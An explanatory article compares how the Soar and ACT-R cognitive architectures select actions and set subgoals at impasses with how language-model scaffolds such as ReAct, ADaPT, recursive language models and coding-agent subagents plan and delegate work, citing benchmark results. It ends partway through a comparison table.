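# Soar and ACT-R as models for language-model reasoning scaffolds

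## What are Soar, ACT-R and language-model scaffolds?

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a set of memories and processes that stays the same for every task. Its designers propose it as the structure of a mind and run it as a computer program. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson, later joined by Christian Lebiere, developed ACT-R at the same university from a line of memory theories that began in 1973. Language-model scaffolds are much newer. A scaffold is the program around a language model that builds its inputs, runs its tools, stores its memories and decides when to call it. It turns a text generator into an agent, a system that can work through a task over many steps.

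Soar's developers aim to build general AI agents, and people have used it to run robots, game characters and simulated pilots. ACT-R's developers aim to model people in enough detail to predict how long someone will take to do a task and how often they will get it right. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) points out that researchers have also built working agents in ACT-R and modelled human behaviour in Soar.

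### Production systems

Soar and ACT-R are both built on a production system, which consists of rules, a working memory and an interpreter. Each production rule has IF conditions that test working memory and a THEN part that changes it or starts an action. Working memory holds the information that can influence the next step. The interpreter repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions hold, chooses among them and carries out the actions.

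The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) includes a small example that counts from 2 to 4. Its working memory has room for a goal, which records a starting number, an end number and a current count (empty at first), and for one fact fetched from long-term memory. The facts have the form "after 2 comes 3". In plain English the three rules are:

- START: IF the goal has a starting number but no count, THEN set the count to the starting number and request the fact about what comes after it.
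- INCREMENT: IF the count differs from the end number and the fetched fact gives the number after the count, THEN print the count, move it up to that next number and request the following fact.
- STOP: IF the count equals the end number, THEN print the count and clear the goal.

| Simulated time | Rule that fires | Count afterwards | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | START | 2 | |
| 0.15 s | INCREMENT | 3 | 2 |
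| 0.25 s | INCREMENT | 4 | 3 |
| 0.30 s | STOP | (goal cleared) | 4 |

Each rule takes 50 milliseconds from selection to firing. In this run each retrieval takes another 50, so the gaps around INCREMENT are wider. STOP doesn't use a retrieved fact, so it fires without waiting for a retrieval. The last fact INCREMENT requested, "after 4 comes 5", arrives at 0.30 seconds and isn't used. No rule matches after that, so the run ends.

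The program doesn't list its rules in order. INCREMENT fires twice because its conditions hold twice. A programmer could add a fourth rule to handle an interruption without changing the other three, and it would take effect whenever its conditions held. But several rules may match at once, so the interpreter needs a policy for choosing among them. Soar and ACT-R have quite different policies.

A bare production system also leaves a good deal open: what working memory may contain, where facts live, how new rules come about, what happens when no rule matches. A cognitive architecture settles these matters once, for all tasks. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define the architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place. The rules and facts are the part that varies from task to task. Neither Soar nor ACT-R has a built-in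 module for planning or for language, so a model that plans must do it through a long series of ordinary cycles. (The discipline is looser in practice than in principle. Laird observes that many ACT-R agents include extra modules built for their particular task.)

### One cycle of Soar

Soar's unit of deliberate action is the operator, which can be anything from adding two numbers to driving a robot forward. Rules propose, compare and apply operators. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides the cycle into five phases (input, elaboration, selection, application and output) and illustrates it with the toy task of building a tower of blocks at a given spot.

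Input brings the latest data from perception and long-term memory into working memory. In the elaboration phase, every rule that matches fires in parallel. Some of these rules add descriptions. A robot's rule might mark any object within eight inches as close enough to pick up, so that other rules can test for the mark instead of the distance. Proposal rules propose operators. In the blocks task, one rule proposes moving a block to the table if it sits on another block and has nothing on top of it. If three blocks in view meet these conditions, the rule fires three times and proposes three operators. Evaluation rules then add preferences, which can rank one operator above another, mark two as equal, mark one as the best possible, or rule one out. A preference can also be a number that estimates future reward. In the blocks task, an evaluation rule rejects any operator that would take a block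 off the tower under construction.

In Soar, anything a rule adds during elaboration lasts only as long as the rule's conditions hold. If something blocks a robot's path, for example, the proposal to move forward disappears without any rule having to delete it.

Once no more rules fire or withdraw, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. If the rejection has left two blocks to choose from, another preference must settle the choice, even if it only declares them equally good. If the preferences don't settle it, Soar reaches an impasse, and all its subgoals arise from impasses. Otherwise, the application rules for the selected operator fire. Their changes to working memory remain after the rules' conditions no longer hold. In this example, one of these rules writes a command to move the block. The output phase sends the command to the motor system, and the cycle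 starts again.

In many older rule systems, a single rule specifies when an action is possible, whether it is a good idea, and how to do it. Soar splits that knowledge across separate rules, so a new reason against an action can be added as one new rule without changing the rules that propose and perform the action.

### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R limits working memory to a small, fixed set of buffers. Each buffer belongs to a module that does one kind of work, such as keeping the goal, retrieving facts, seeing or moving the hands. A buffer holds one chunk, a small record with named slots and values. For example, a chunk for an addition fact might have slots containing three, four and seven.

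*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R's cycle. The production system finds the rules that match the pattern in the buffers, one rule fires, and its actions change the buffers or send requests to the modules. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. The modules run in parallel, and each also does much of its own work in parallel (a memory search covers many chunks at once). The bottlenecks are that each buffer can hold only one chunk and only one rule can fire per cycle.

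When several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility. In the 2004 version, the utility of a rule is U = P × G − C, where P is the estimated probability of reaching the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities on each cycle, so the chance of choosing a rule is proportional to e^(U/t), where t sets the amount of noise and is usually about 0.5. At that setting, if two rules match and their utilities differ by 1, the better rule fires about 88% of the time. ACT-R estimates P and C from past successes, failures and costs, so a model gradually shifts from a worse strategy to a better one, much as people do. Current versions update utility from reward instead, but they still add noise when choosing between rules.

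ACT-R's one-rule limit is a claim about people, and it can be tested by timing them. Anderson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants practised two tasks, pressing a key to show where a mark had appeared and speaking a word to classify a tone. The key press took 279 milliseconds and the spoken response 445 when the tasks were done separately, compared with 283 and 456 when they were done together. A central bottleneck could make one task wait for the other, but in the ACT-R model this hardly ever happens, because the tone takes longer to detect and the two tasks need the production system at different moments. The model still predicts some interference, up to 50 milliseconds in the worst case. A later analysis found a little interference after long practice, but gave 20 to 40 milliseconds as the more likely figure. Anderson and colleagues concede that ACT-R cannot predict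 zero interference, and that it may need direct links between modules if zero is correct.

### What the two have in common

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom summarised what Soar and ACT-R have in common as the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract design that fits both. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. Procedural memory is knowledge of what to do and when, and it takes effect as soon as its conditions hold. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences, which affect action only after they are retrieved into working memory. Each retrieval starts with a cue, a partial description of the item wanted, and only one retrieval can run at a time.

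Soar and ACT-R both select a single deliberate act per cycle, an operator in Soar and a rule in ACT-R. Researchers who model people with either system allow about 50 milliseconds for that act. Both systems learn which acts lead to good results, and both create new rules from old ones. They keep statistics on their memories, such as how recently and how often a fact has been used. The architecture uses these statistics to guide retrieval and choice, but rules cannot inspect or change them.

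Laird considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. Soar's working memory is a graph of linked symbols with no upper limit. An ACT-R model soon runs out of buffers and has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later, which takes time and can fail. Soar's design makes complex agents easier to build, but ACT-R's is more informative about human short-term memory because its limits show up in the model's behaviour.

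### Language models and the ReAct loop

A language model takes in and returns text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a function from tokens to tokens with no persistent state. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this function, and ordinary use doesn't change them. If a model works out a difficult procedure on Monday, it has no trace of that work on Tuesday unless another program saved a record and puts it into the input.

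The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, and text outside it does not affect the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the window the agent's working memory and writes its limit as a budget, C ≥ S + M + T + H + R. The window size (C) must accommodate the standing instructions (S), retrieved memories (M), descriptions of the available tools (T), the history so far (H) and space for the reply (R). C is fixed, but H grows with every step, and one long web page or program log can fill much of the window.

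Language models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one. On its own, this method gives the model no access to the outside world, and a false claim in an early step remains in the text that later steps build on.

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, combines the written steps with actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with an agent whose context is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and adds L, the whole of language, to its set of possible actions, A. An action from A changes or queries the environment, which returns an observation. An item from L is a thought, which has no outside effect but joins the context, where it can influence later steps.

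For questions answered using Wikipedia, the actions were search (fetch the opening sentences of a page), lookup (find the next sentence containing a given string) and finish (give the answer). To answer which of two magazines is older, for example, the model first writes a thought that it should search for the first magazine and then the second, followed by a search action. The surrounding program runs the search and appends the opening sentences of the page to the text. The model then writes a second thought, that this magazine started in 1844, and searches for the other. After the next observation, it compares the years and issues the finish action. The model's weights don't change between steps, so only the accumulated text carries information from one step to the next.

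ReAct's original results were mixed. With Google's PaLM-540B model, it scored 60.9% on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% for chain-of-thought reasoning alone and 58.9% for actions without thoughts. On multi-step questions it scored 27.4%, slightly below chain-of-thought's 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures on those questions. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including frequent loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Basic ReAct has no mechanism for detecting a lack of progress, which Soar treats as an impasse.

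*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's successes. In its experiments on a household text game, the gains came from the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to the 2022 claim about why the method worked. It matters less for the loop as a way of organising an agent, which is still used with newer models and prompts.

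### The scaffold

The scaffold is the program that runs the search, appends the result, calls the model again and detects the finish action. Many engineers now call it a harness, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a program as a harness only if it does four things during the task: it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools, manages what enters and leaves the context, and applies at least one control, such as a limit or a check on results, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both meet this definition.

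*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. After an initial set-up, the scaffold assembles the context, calls the model, and checks whether the reply is a final answer or a tool request. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and collects the result. If the accumulated text has passed a threshold, the scaffold compresses it before repeating the loop. Like Soar's cycle, the loop begins with input and ends with output. But Soar proposes, compares and selects through separate rules that anyone can inspect, whereas the scaffold does all three in a single model call.

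The scaffold still determines much of what the agent does. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that scaffold code changes far more often than models do, and that a scaffold update can change which tools an agent has, how it manages context or when it stops, even if the model stays the same.

A scaffold's builders therefore have to make decisions that used to fall to designers of cognitive architectures. They must decide what to remember. The context window can become the limiting factor on long programming jobs, according to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists moving state out of the window and storing reusable experience among a scaffold's ordinary functions. The CoALA framework (2023) classifies such stores using the categories of cognitive architecture. Builders must also decide when to break up a task. The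 system in *Harness as a Language* (2026) lets the model write code that delegates parts of a job to further copies of the agent, which can delegate in turn. And because the model's weights stay fixed, builders must decide what to keep from experience and in what form. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), the model and tools never change, and learning changes only the scaffold's code. Soar and ACT-R contain mechanisms for all of these decisions, specified in enough detail to run.

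## How does Soar set itself subgoals when it is stuck?

Soar creates a subgoal only when it reaches an impasse, to resolve that impasse. Programmers never write instructions to set subgoals. This works because Soar represents every task as a search.

### Problem spaces

A problem space consists of states, which are possible situations, and operators, which turn one state into another. Soar solves a problem by starting from one state and applying operators until it reaches a desired state. In 1980, Newell hypothesised that all goal-directed behaviour takes this form, which he called the problem space hypothesis.

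The usual example is the eight puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one blank cell. Its states are the arrangements of the tiles, and its operators slide a neighbouring tile into the blank. Hardly any of these states are in memory at the start, so Soar has to generate them by applying operators. The operators also limit the possible solutions. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues pointed out in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1989) that if sliding is the only operator, Soar can't lift a tile off the board and therefore needs no rule against it.

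Soar's designers regard routine work as the limiting case of search, in which the rules pick out the right operator at every step. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, support this view with R1-Soar, a partial copy of a large program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. Their basic version had 232 rules, none of which used knowledge specific to computers to choose between operators, and it took 1,731 decision cycles to complete one small job. Adding two rules for choosing operators cut that to 243 cycles, and adding another eight cut it to 150, which turned a long search into something close to a routine.

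### Preferences

In the 1987 version of Soar, rules could add seven kinds of preference:

- Acceptable: the operator is a candidate.
- Reject: Soar should not select the operator.
- Better and worse: the operator ranks above or below another one that the preference names.
- Best and worst: the operator is as good, or as bad, as any could be.
- Indifferent: it doesn't matter whether Soar selects this operator or another.

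The decision procedure, which contains no knowledge of any task, begins with the operators that are acceptable and not rejected. Operator x dominates operator y if x is rated better than y and y is not also rated better than x. The procedure discards every dominated operator. If a single operator remains, Soar selects it. If several remain and all are mutually indifferent, Soar keeps the current operator if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. In any other case, Soar reaches an impasse.

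Rules fire independently, so a rule cannot test what the others have added. This is why a rejection overrides an acceptable preference, so that one rule can exclude an operator another rule has proposed. It is also why the definition of dominance has two parts. If one rule adds x > y and another adds y > x, neither operator dominates, and both remain candidates.

Soar picks at random between operators only if some preference implies that the choice doesn't matter. It doesn't treat two operators as equal merely because no rule has compared them. If it lacks the knowledge to choose, it reaches an impasse, whereas many AI systems would guess or stop.

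Soar's current manual describes a longer, eight-step procedure. It adds preferences that require or prohibit an operator, and numbers that bias a random choice. Unlike the 1987 version, it does not infer that A is indifferent to C when A is indifferent to B and B is indifferent to C.

### Types of impasse

*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) distinguishes four impasses. The last column of the table gives each one's nearest equivalent in current Soar.

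| Impasse | When it arises | Example | Current Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several candidates remain, and the preferences neither rank them nor make them equal | Three tiles could slide into the blank, and no rule compares the moves | Operator tie |
| Conflict | Two or more candidates are each better than the other | One rule ranks sliding left above sliding down, and another ranks them the other way round | Operator conflict |
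| No-change | The rules finish firing without suggesting any change | Soar has selected an operator for factoring a polynomial, but no rule carries it out | Operator no-change, or state no-change if there is no operator to select |
| Rejection | Rules have rejected every candidate, including the current one | Soar has tried every available move and found each one wanting | State no-change |

A conflict arises when Soar's knowledge is inconsistent, and the other three arise when it is incomplete. Laird groups ties and conflicts together, so he counts three types in current Soar. The manual adds a rarer type, constraint failure, which occurs when, for example, two rules each require a different operator. Early Soar also used preferences to choose the problem space and the state, so it could get stuck on those choices too. Current Soar uses preferences only for operators, and the conditions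 of the proposal rules define the problem space implicitly.

Some impasses don't require further reasoning. If a robot has begun a movement that takes several cycles, the same operator stays selected and Soar registers an operator no-change impasse, but the right response is usually to wait for the movement to finish.

Soar does not reach an impasse every time it is in trouble. One optional rule for the eight puzzle marks a move as best if it puts a tile in its final position. This is sometimes a mistake, because a solution may require moving that tile away again. The preference still settles the decision, so Soar makes the wrong move without reaching an impasse. Impasses arise when knowledge is missing or contradictory, so Soar has to recover from consistent but false knowledge in other ways, such as backtracking.

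### Substates

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a new problem context in working memory. In the 1987 version, each new substate recorded the type of impasse, the kind of choice that had failed and the operators involved. It also had a link to the context above and empty slots for a problem space, a state and an operator. Ordinary rules can test all of this, so Soar can use information about a failed decision when making the next one.

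Soar runs its usual decision cycle in the substate. Current Soar gives each substate its own preferences, so reasoning there doesn't disturb the decision in the state above. A substate can read everything in the states above it and query long-term memory. Perception and motor connections run only through the top state, where other rules can monitor every exchange with the outside world.

If Soar gets stuck in a substate, it creates another one below it. Each context can have only one impasse at a time, so it has at most one substate directly below it. The contexts therefore form a stack, with the original task at the top and the substate for the most recent impasse at the bottom.

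A substate disappears as soon as its impasse does. On every cycle, the decision procedure checks the contexts from the top down. If it can make a new decision at some level, it does so and removes everything below that level. An impasse can end for reasons unrelated to the work in the substate. Suppose a robot is deciding which of several blocks to move, and a person takes away all but one. Soar retracts the proposals for the missing blocks, selects the remaining candidate, and removes the substate, even though the comparison there is unfinished.

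Soar keeps only the results of the substate, which are the structures and preferences that belong to a higher context, and automatically deletes the rest. In the 1980s few AI systems checked all their goals continuously, because the checks took a lot of computation. Laird and colleagues could include them in Soar because the architecture creates every goal itself, and the procedure that detects impasses also detects when they are over.

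Soar defines when a subgoal ends but does not distinguish success from failure. A subgoal for carrying out an operator may end because the substate has produced the new state, or because a rule has rejected the operator as hopeless. Either change lets the decision in the state above go forward.

### The eight puzzle step by step

In the 1987 example, Soar starts from the board on the left and has to reach the one on the right.

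```
Start        Goal

2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Tile 6 can slide down into the blank, tile 5 can slide left and tile 7 can slide right. A proposal rule fires once for each move and makes all three acceptable. If no rule compares them, they tie, and Soar creates a substate.

Soar's default rules, which apply to any task, now propose an operator called evaluate-object for each of the three moves. Choosing among these evaluations could lead to an endless series of ties. The default rules prevent this by marking the evaluations as indifferent, so Soar picks one at random. Suppose it evaluates "down" first.

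No rule can directly evaluate the move "down", so Soar reaches a second impasse, an operator no-change, and creates a second substate. There, the default rules set up the original board again and try the move on it. This lookahead happens only in the substate, so the real task doesn't advance. A task-specific rule then scores the resulting board +1 if the tile has moved into its final position, −1 if it has moved out of it, and 0 if it was out of place before and after.

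| Move | Tile | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 6 | Moves into its final position | +1 |
| Left | 5 | Moves out of its final position | −1 |
| Right | 7 | Moves out of its final position | −1 |

Each score resolves one no-change impasse, and Soar returns to the first substate to evaluate the next move. Once Soar has all the scores, it uses rules to convert them into preferences: "down" is better than "left", "down" is better than "right", and "left" and "right" are indifferent. These preferences break the tie in the original decision, so the substate disappears and Soar applies "down" to the actual state of the task.

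The blank is now in the centre, and Soar needs another move. If it again has no rule to compare the candidates, it repeats the process. This time, sliding 8 down and sliding 1 to the right tie for the highest score, 0, so the rules mark them as indifferent and Soar picks one at random. Only sliding 8 down is on the shortest route to the goal, but Soar can't tell this from its scoring rule, which looks at a single tile.

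Soar doesn't always have to evaluate every candidate. In an example from Laird and colleagues' 1985 paper, the immediate task was to get the blank into the centre, and three moves tied. The first move Soar tried in lookahead achieved this, so Soar returned a preference for that move to the original decision. Both substates disappeared at once, before Soar had examined the other two moves. Soar also saves such results as new rules, so it can avoid the same impasse later.

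### Why the subgoaling is universal

Laird and his colleagues called this capability universal subgoaling. Every subgoal arises automatically from an impasse, and any decision can become a subgoal. In the eight puzzle, Soar used one substate to decide which move to choose and another to decide how to evaluate a move. It can also use a substate to work out how to carry out an operator, or how to reach a state where the operator can be applied. Decisions inside substates can lead to further substates, so Soar can reason about its own reasoning to any depth.

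Soar also uses this mechanism to break a task into parts. A cleaning robot might select an operator called "fetch", which no rule can carry out directly. This leads to an operator no-change impasse and a substate, where rules propose smaller operators such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Some of these will need substates of their own. The breakdown depends on the knowledge available at the time and can change if the situation does. Laird contrasts this with planning systems that store a fixed breakdown of each task.

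Rosenbloom and colleagues are less sure that impasses produce every subgoal Soar needs. Checking whether a goal has been reached, or whether a plan is going well, can take a lot of reasoning. Soar can do this in a substate, but only if a rule first proposes an operator for checking. Lack of progress doesn't create an impasse by itself. They leave open whether these checking goals should arise automatically.

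### How search methods emerge

AI textbooks describe many general search methods, called weak methods, that need little knowledge of the task. In hill climbing, the program always moves to the neighbouring state with the best score. In means-ends analysis, it chooses actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. A conventional program has separate code for each method and some way to choose among them.

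The eight-puzzle example was hill climbing, although no rule specified that method. The problem space already supplied the states, the operators and the need to choose. One piece of knowledge scored the states, and another gave preference to operators that led to better scores. If we remove the scoring rule and leave only a test for the finished puzzle, the same impasses produce depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as possible before trying another. A rule for preferring moves that reduce the difference from the goal produces means-ends analysis. In a two-player game, the knowledge that an opponent makes every other move produces minimax, in which each side is assumed to play its best move. By 1989, versions of Soar had demonstrated more than 30 search methods.

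Soar's subgoaling can reproduce what looks like a fixed procedure, such as column subtraction. Rosenbloom and colleagues put the basic acts of subtraction, such as writing a digit or borrowing from the next column, into a single problem space. To solve 22 − 3, Soar selects the operator that writes the difference in the right-hand column. It can't apply this operator, because 3 is larger than 2. By default, Soar responds to such an impasse by looking for a state in which the operator will work. It borrows ten, turns the 2 into 12, and writes 9. The resulting goal hierarchy resembled one the researchers had programmed by hand in an earlier version.

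Soar's search methods do emerge when it gets stuck, but they depend on many shared default rules. In 1989 there were 55, of which 33 set up the lookahead search for ties and ten set up the search for a state in which an operator applies. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought some of this knowledge should count as part of the architecture, but they couldn't tell how much. The subtraction program also needed advice on which operators to try first. Its test for success checked only that every column had an answer, so it would have accepted wrong answers.

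### What it costs

Soar creates its own subgoals, but they are useful only if it has operators to try in them, and a designer has to supply the problem spaces that contain those operators. Even the eight puzzle took seven rules to set up the board, create and apply the moves, and recognise the goal. A larger version of R1-Soar had 34 operators in nine problem spaces, all designed by people. In the 1980s a programmer also had to choose the top-level task, since no impasse could supply it. Later agents have learned the structure of some tasks from instruction, which reduces the programming, but someone still has to teach them.

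Subgoaling can also waste effort. Without default rules or knowledge of the task, Soar has nothing to do in a new substate. That is itself an impasse, so Soar creates another empty substate, and so on. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this a "bottomless pit", and the default rules exist partly to prevent it. For some impasses, the default rules reject an earlier choice so that Soar can try something else. If an attempt to break a tie fails completely, they mark the candidates as indifferent and let Soar pick one.

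Even a search that ends can take a long time. The R1-Soar job that needed 1,731 cycles ran for about 29 minutes on a 1980s computer, compared with two and a half minutes for the version with the most advice. Laird notes that rules in a substate can track the time and trigger an imperfect or even random choice if it is running short. Deciding when to stop thinking therefore also depends on the agent's knowledge.

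### Goals in ACT-R

When no rule matches the contents of its buffers, ACT-R doesn't automatically create a subgoal, meaning a new context in which to work on the problem. Laird observes that none of its buffers shows whether a rule was successfully selected, so no other rule can test for this. A rule has to create the subgoal by changing the contents of the goal buffer. That buffer holds only one chunk, so it can't keep the old goal alongside the new one.

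In the 1990s ACT-R kept suspended goals on a stack. A rule could put a new goal on top, and when the model finished with it, the previous goal came back intact. This was convenient for programmers, but it implied that people never lose track of what they were doing.

Researchers can test that claim with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving the largest disc requires clearing away the smaller ones first, so the player must suspend one goal to work on another, often several times over. If people store goals in a perfect stack, returning to a suspended goal should take no extra time or effort. In 2001 John Anderson and Scott Douglass reported evidence from this puzzle that it does.

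In 2002, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed an alternative model that keeps goals in ordinary declarative memory rather than in a special store. Each goal has an activation, a number that estimates how likely the model is to need it now. Old goals interfere with the current one, a new goal takes time to become strong enough to guide behaviour, and a suspended goal needs a suitable cue to bring it back. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi. ACT-R no longer has a built-in goal stack, and its models now have to retrieve an old goal like any other fact, with the same risk of failure.

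Soar still has its stack, and a suspended state stays in working memory as long as its impasse lasts. This makes planning and reasoning about one's own reasoning easier to build in Soar, and Laird describes such abilities as relatively unexplored in ACT-R. He suggests a possible compromise that would combine Soar's operators and ACT-R's limited working memory with one extra buffer to describe an impasse, allowing at least one level of reasoning about a failure. He leaves open whether one level is enough for complex thought and whether human minds work within such a limit.

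## Do language-model scaffolds set subgoals in the same way?

Mostly they don't. Soar creates a subgoal when its rules fail to settle a decision, whereas language-model scaffolds follow one of three other policies:

- **Planning in advance:** the model lists the subtasks before it starts, then works through the list.
- **Decomposition after failure:** the model tries the whole task and breaks it up only if the attempt fails.
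- **Self-calls:** the model hands parts of the task to further copies of itself, each with its own context, whenever it chooses.

### Tree of Thoughts and ADaPT

Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, added deliberate search to language models. The scaffold prompts the model to generate several possible next steps and rate them, then explores the most promising ones. This resembles Soar's lookahead in the eight puzzle. But Soar looks ahead only when its preferences leave a choice open, while Tree of Thoughts generates and rates alternatives even when the choice is obvious.

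Researchers disagree about whether this counts as setting subgoals. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) lists it as a form of hierarchical decomposition. In *ADaPT* (2023), Prasad, Koller and colleagues object that such search methods explore many attempts at the whole task, even if the model is struggling with only one part.

ADaPT, short for as-needed decomposition and planning, breaks up only the part that fails. It works as follows:

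1. An executor, which is a ReAct-style agent, attempts the task.
2. If it writes "task completed", the procedure returns success.
3. If it doesn't succeed, a planner (another call to a language model) writes a short plan, usually of three to five steps, and joins the steps with AND or OR.
4. The procedure starts again from the beginning on each step, down to a maximum depth.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The executor fails, so the planner divides the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug either, the planner divides that step into looking on the countertop or in the cabinet, and the search stops at the first success. A fixed plan can't adapt like this, and nobody knows beforehand whether the mug will be easy to find.

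Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on a household text game (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan in advance | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Retry the whole task | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

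Retrying used a similar number of model calls, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. ADaPT also broke harder tasks down further, averaging 1.9 levels when it succeeded at recipes with two layers of ingredients and 2.8 when it succeeded at recipes with three.

ADaPT is the closest of these designs to Soar's operator no-change impasse, in which the agent has chosen something to do but can't carry it out. It also avoids one of Soar's main drawbacks, the need for a person to supply or teach the operators, because its planner draws on the language model's general knowledge.

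### Recursive language models and context folding

Newer systems leave the decision to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the recursive language model, in which the scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model first sees only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reading the rest. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and call another model on the pieces, often inside a loop. The results go into variables, and the process ends when the model sets a variable called "Final".

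Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the self-calls. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long dataset, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. Moving the text into a variable raised the score to 43.9 without any self-calls. One level of self-calls raised it to 58.0, and three levels raised it to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at programming, did worse with more depth. On questions about code, it scored 66% without self-calls and 44% with three levels. Its code often contained syntax errors, and deeper calls repeated the problem.

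The choice of subtasks also affects performance. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model, but its score on the mathematics questions fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints on how to break up the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. So even a strong model may benefit from the kind of advice that Soar's designers put into problem spaces.

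Context folding (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*) gives the model two tools. "Branch" opens a temporary line of work on a subtask, and "return" closes it. The scaffold then removes the intermediate steps from the context and keeps only a short message about the outcome. After training in this method, a 36-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token window scored 62.0% on a web-research test. The same model scored 54.0% with ordinary ReAct, standard reinforcement learning and a window ten times as large. On a bug-fixing test, the scores were much closer, at 58.0% with folding and 57.4% with ReAct. Without the training, the folding agent scored lower than the long-window agent on both tests.

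*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) also makes a mathematical case for recursion. It compares methods by S, the amount of text the model can see at once. An agent that keeps all its work in one context, even with summarising, can solve only problems that need memory at most roughly proportional to S. With recursion of unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, because only the current context has to fit in the window. But the number of nested contexts may also grow exponentially, and any fixed limit on depth removes the theoretical advantage over summarising.

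Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the same game-tree searches for four-by-four Go. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model using ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and 5.6% for one that could erase and summarise its work in one context.

### Subagents in coding tools

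A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that the model in Codex CLI has tools to start subagents, send them input, wait for them and close them, and that the scaffold removes these tools at a maximum depth. Claude Code allows three layers by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Under Yang and colleagues' theorem, such limits rule out the exponential gain, so the practical benefit has to come from shorter contexts, parallel work or independent checking.

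Soar creates a substate because it has reached an impasse and can't continue, but a coding agent usually starts a subagent for almost the opposite reason, to delegate work it could probably have done itself. Under one scaffold's instructions, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the model should delegate a subtask that is easy enough for a subagent and can run alongside the main work.

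This can still save a lot of reading. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step adds one page to the context, and the model rereads all earlier pages at every step. It rereads 4,950 pages. If the task splits into two halves of 50 steps and the second half needs only one page from the first, the total is about 2,500. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, call such a narrow connection a bridge edge, because removing it would separate the two parts of the task. Their scaffold, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE raised the score on a set of everyday tasks from 62.3 to 74.4. On command-line tasks, where the steps depend more on one another, SAIGE scored 75.1 and a single agent scored 77.1. Allowing subagents to start their own subagents lowered the scores in tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

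Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks with and without subagents. On the longest tasks, Claude Code completed six of 28 with subagents and two without. Codex completed one more with them, and Kimi Code completed no more. On ordinary bug fixes, subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%. Subagents increased token use by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31 and made the average job take longer in 14 of 15 comparisons.

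### Comparison with a Soar substate

| | What starts it | What it inherits | What it returns | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar substate | An impasse | Access to every state above it | Changes to higher states | When the decision above can go forward |
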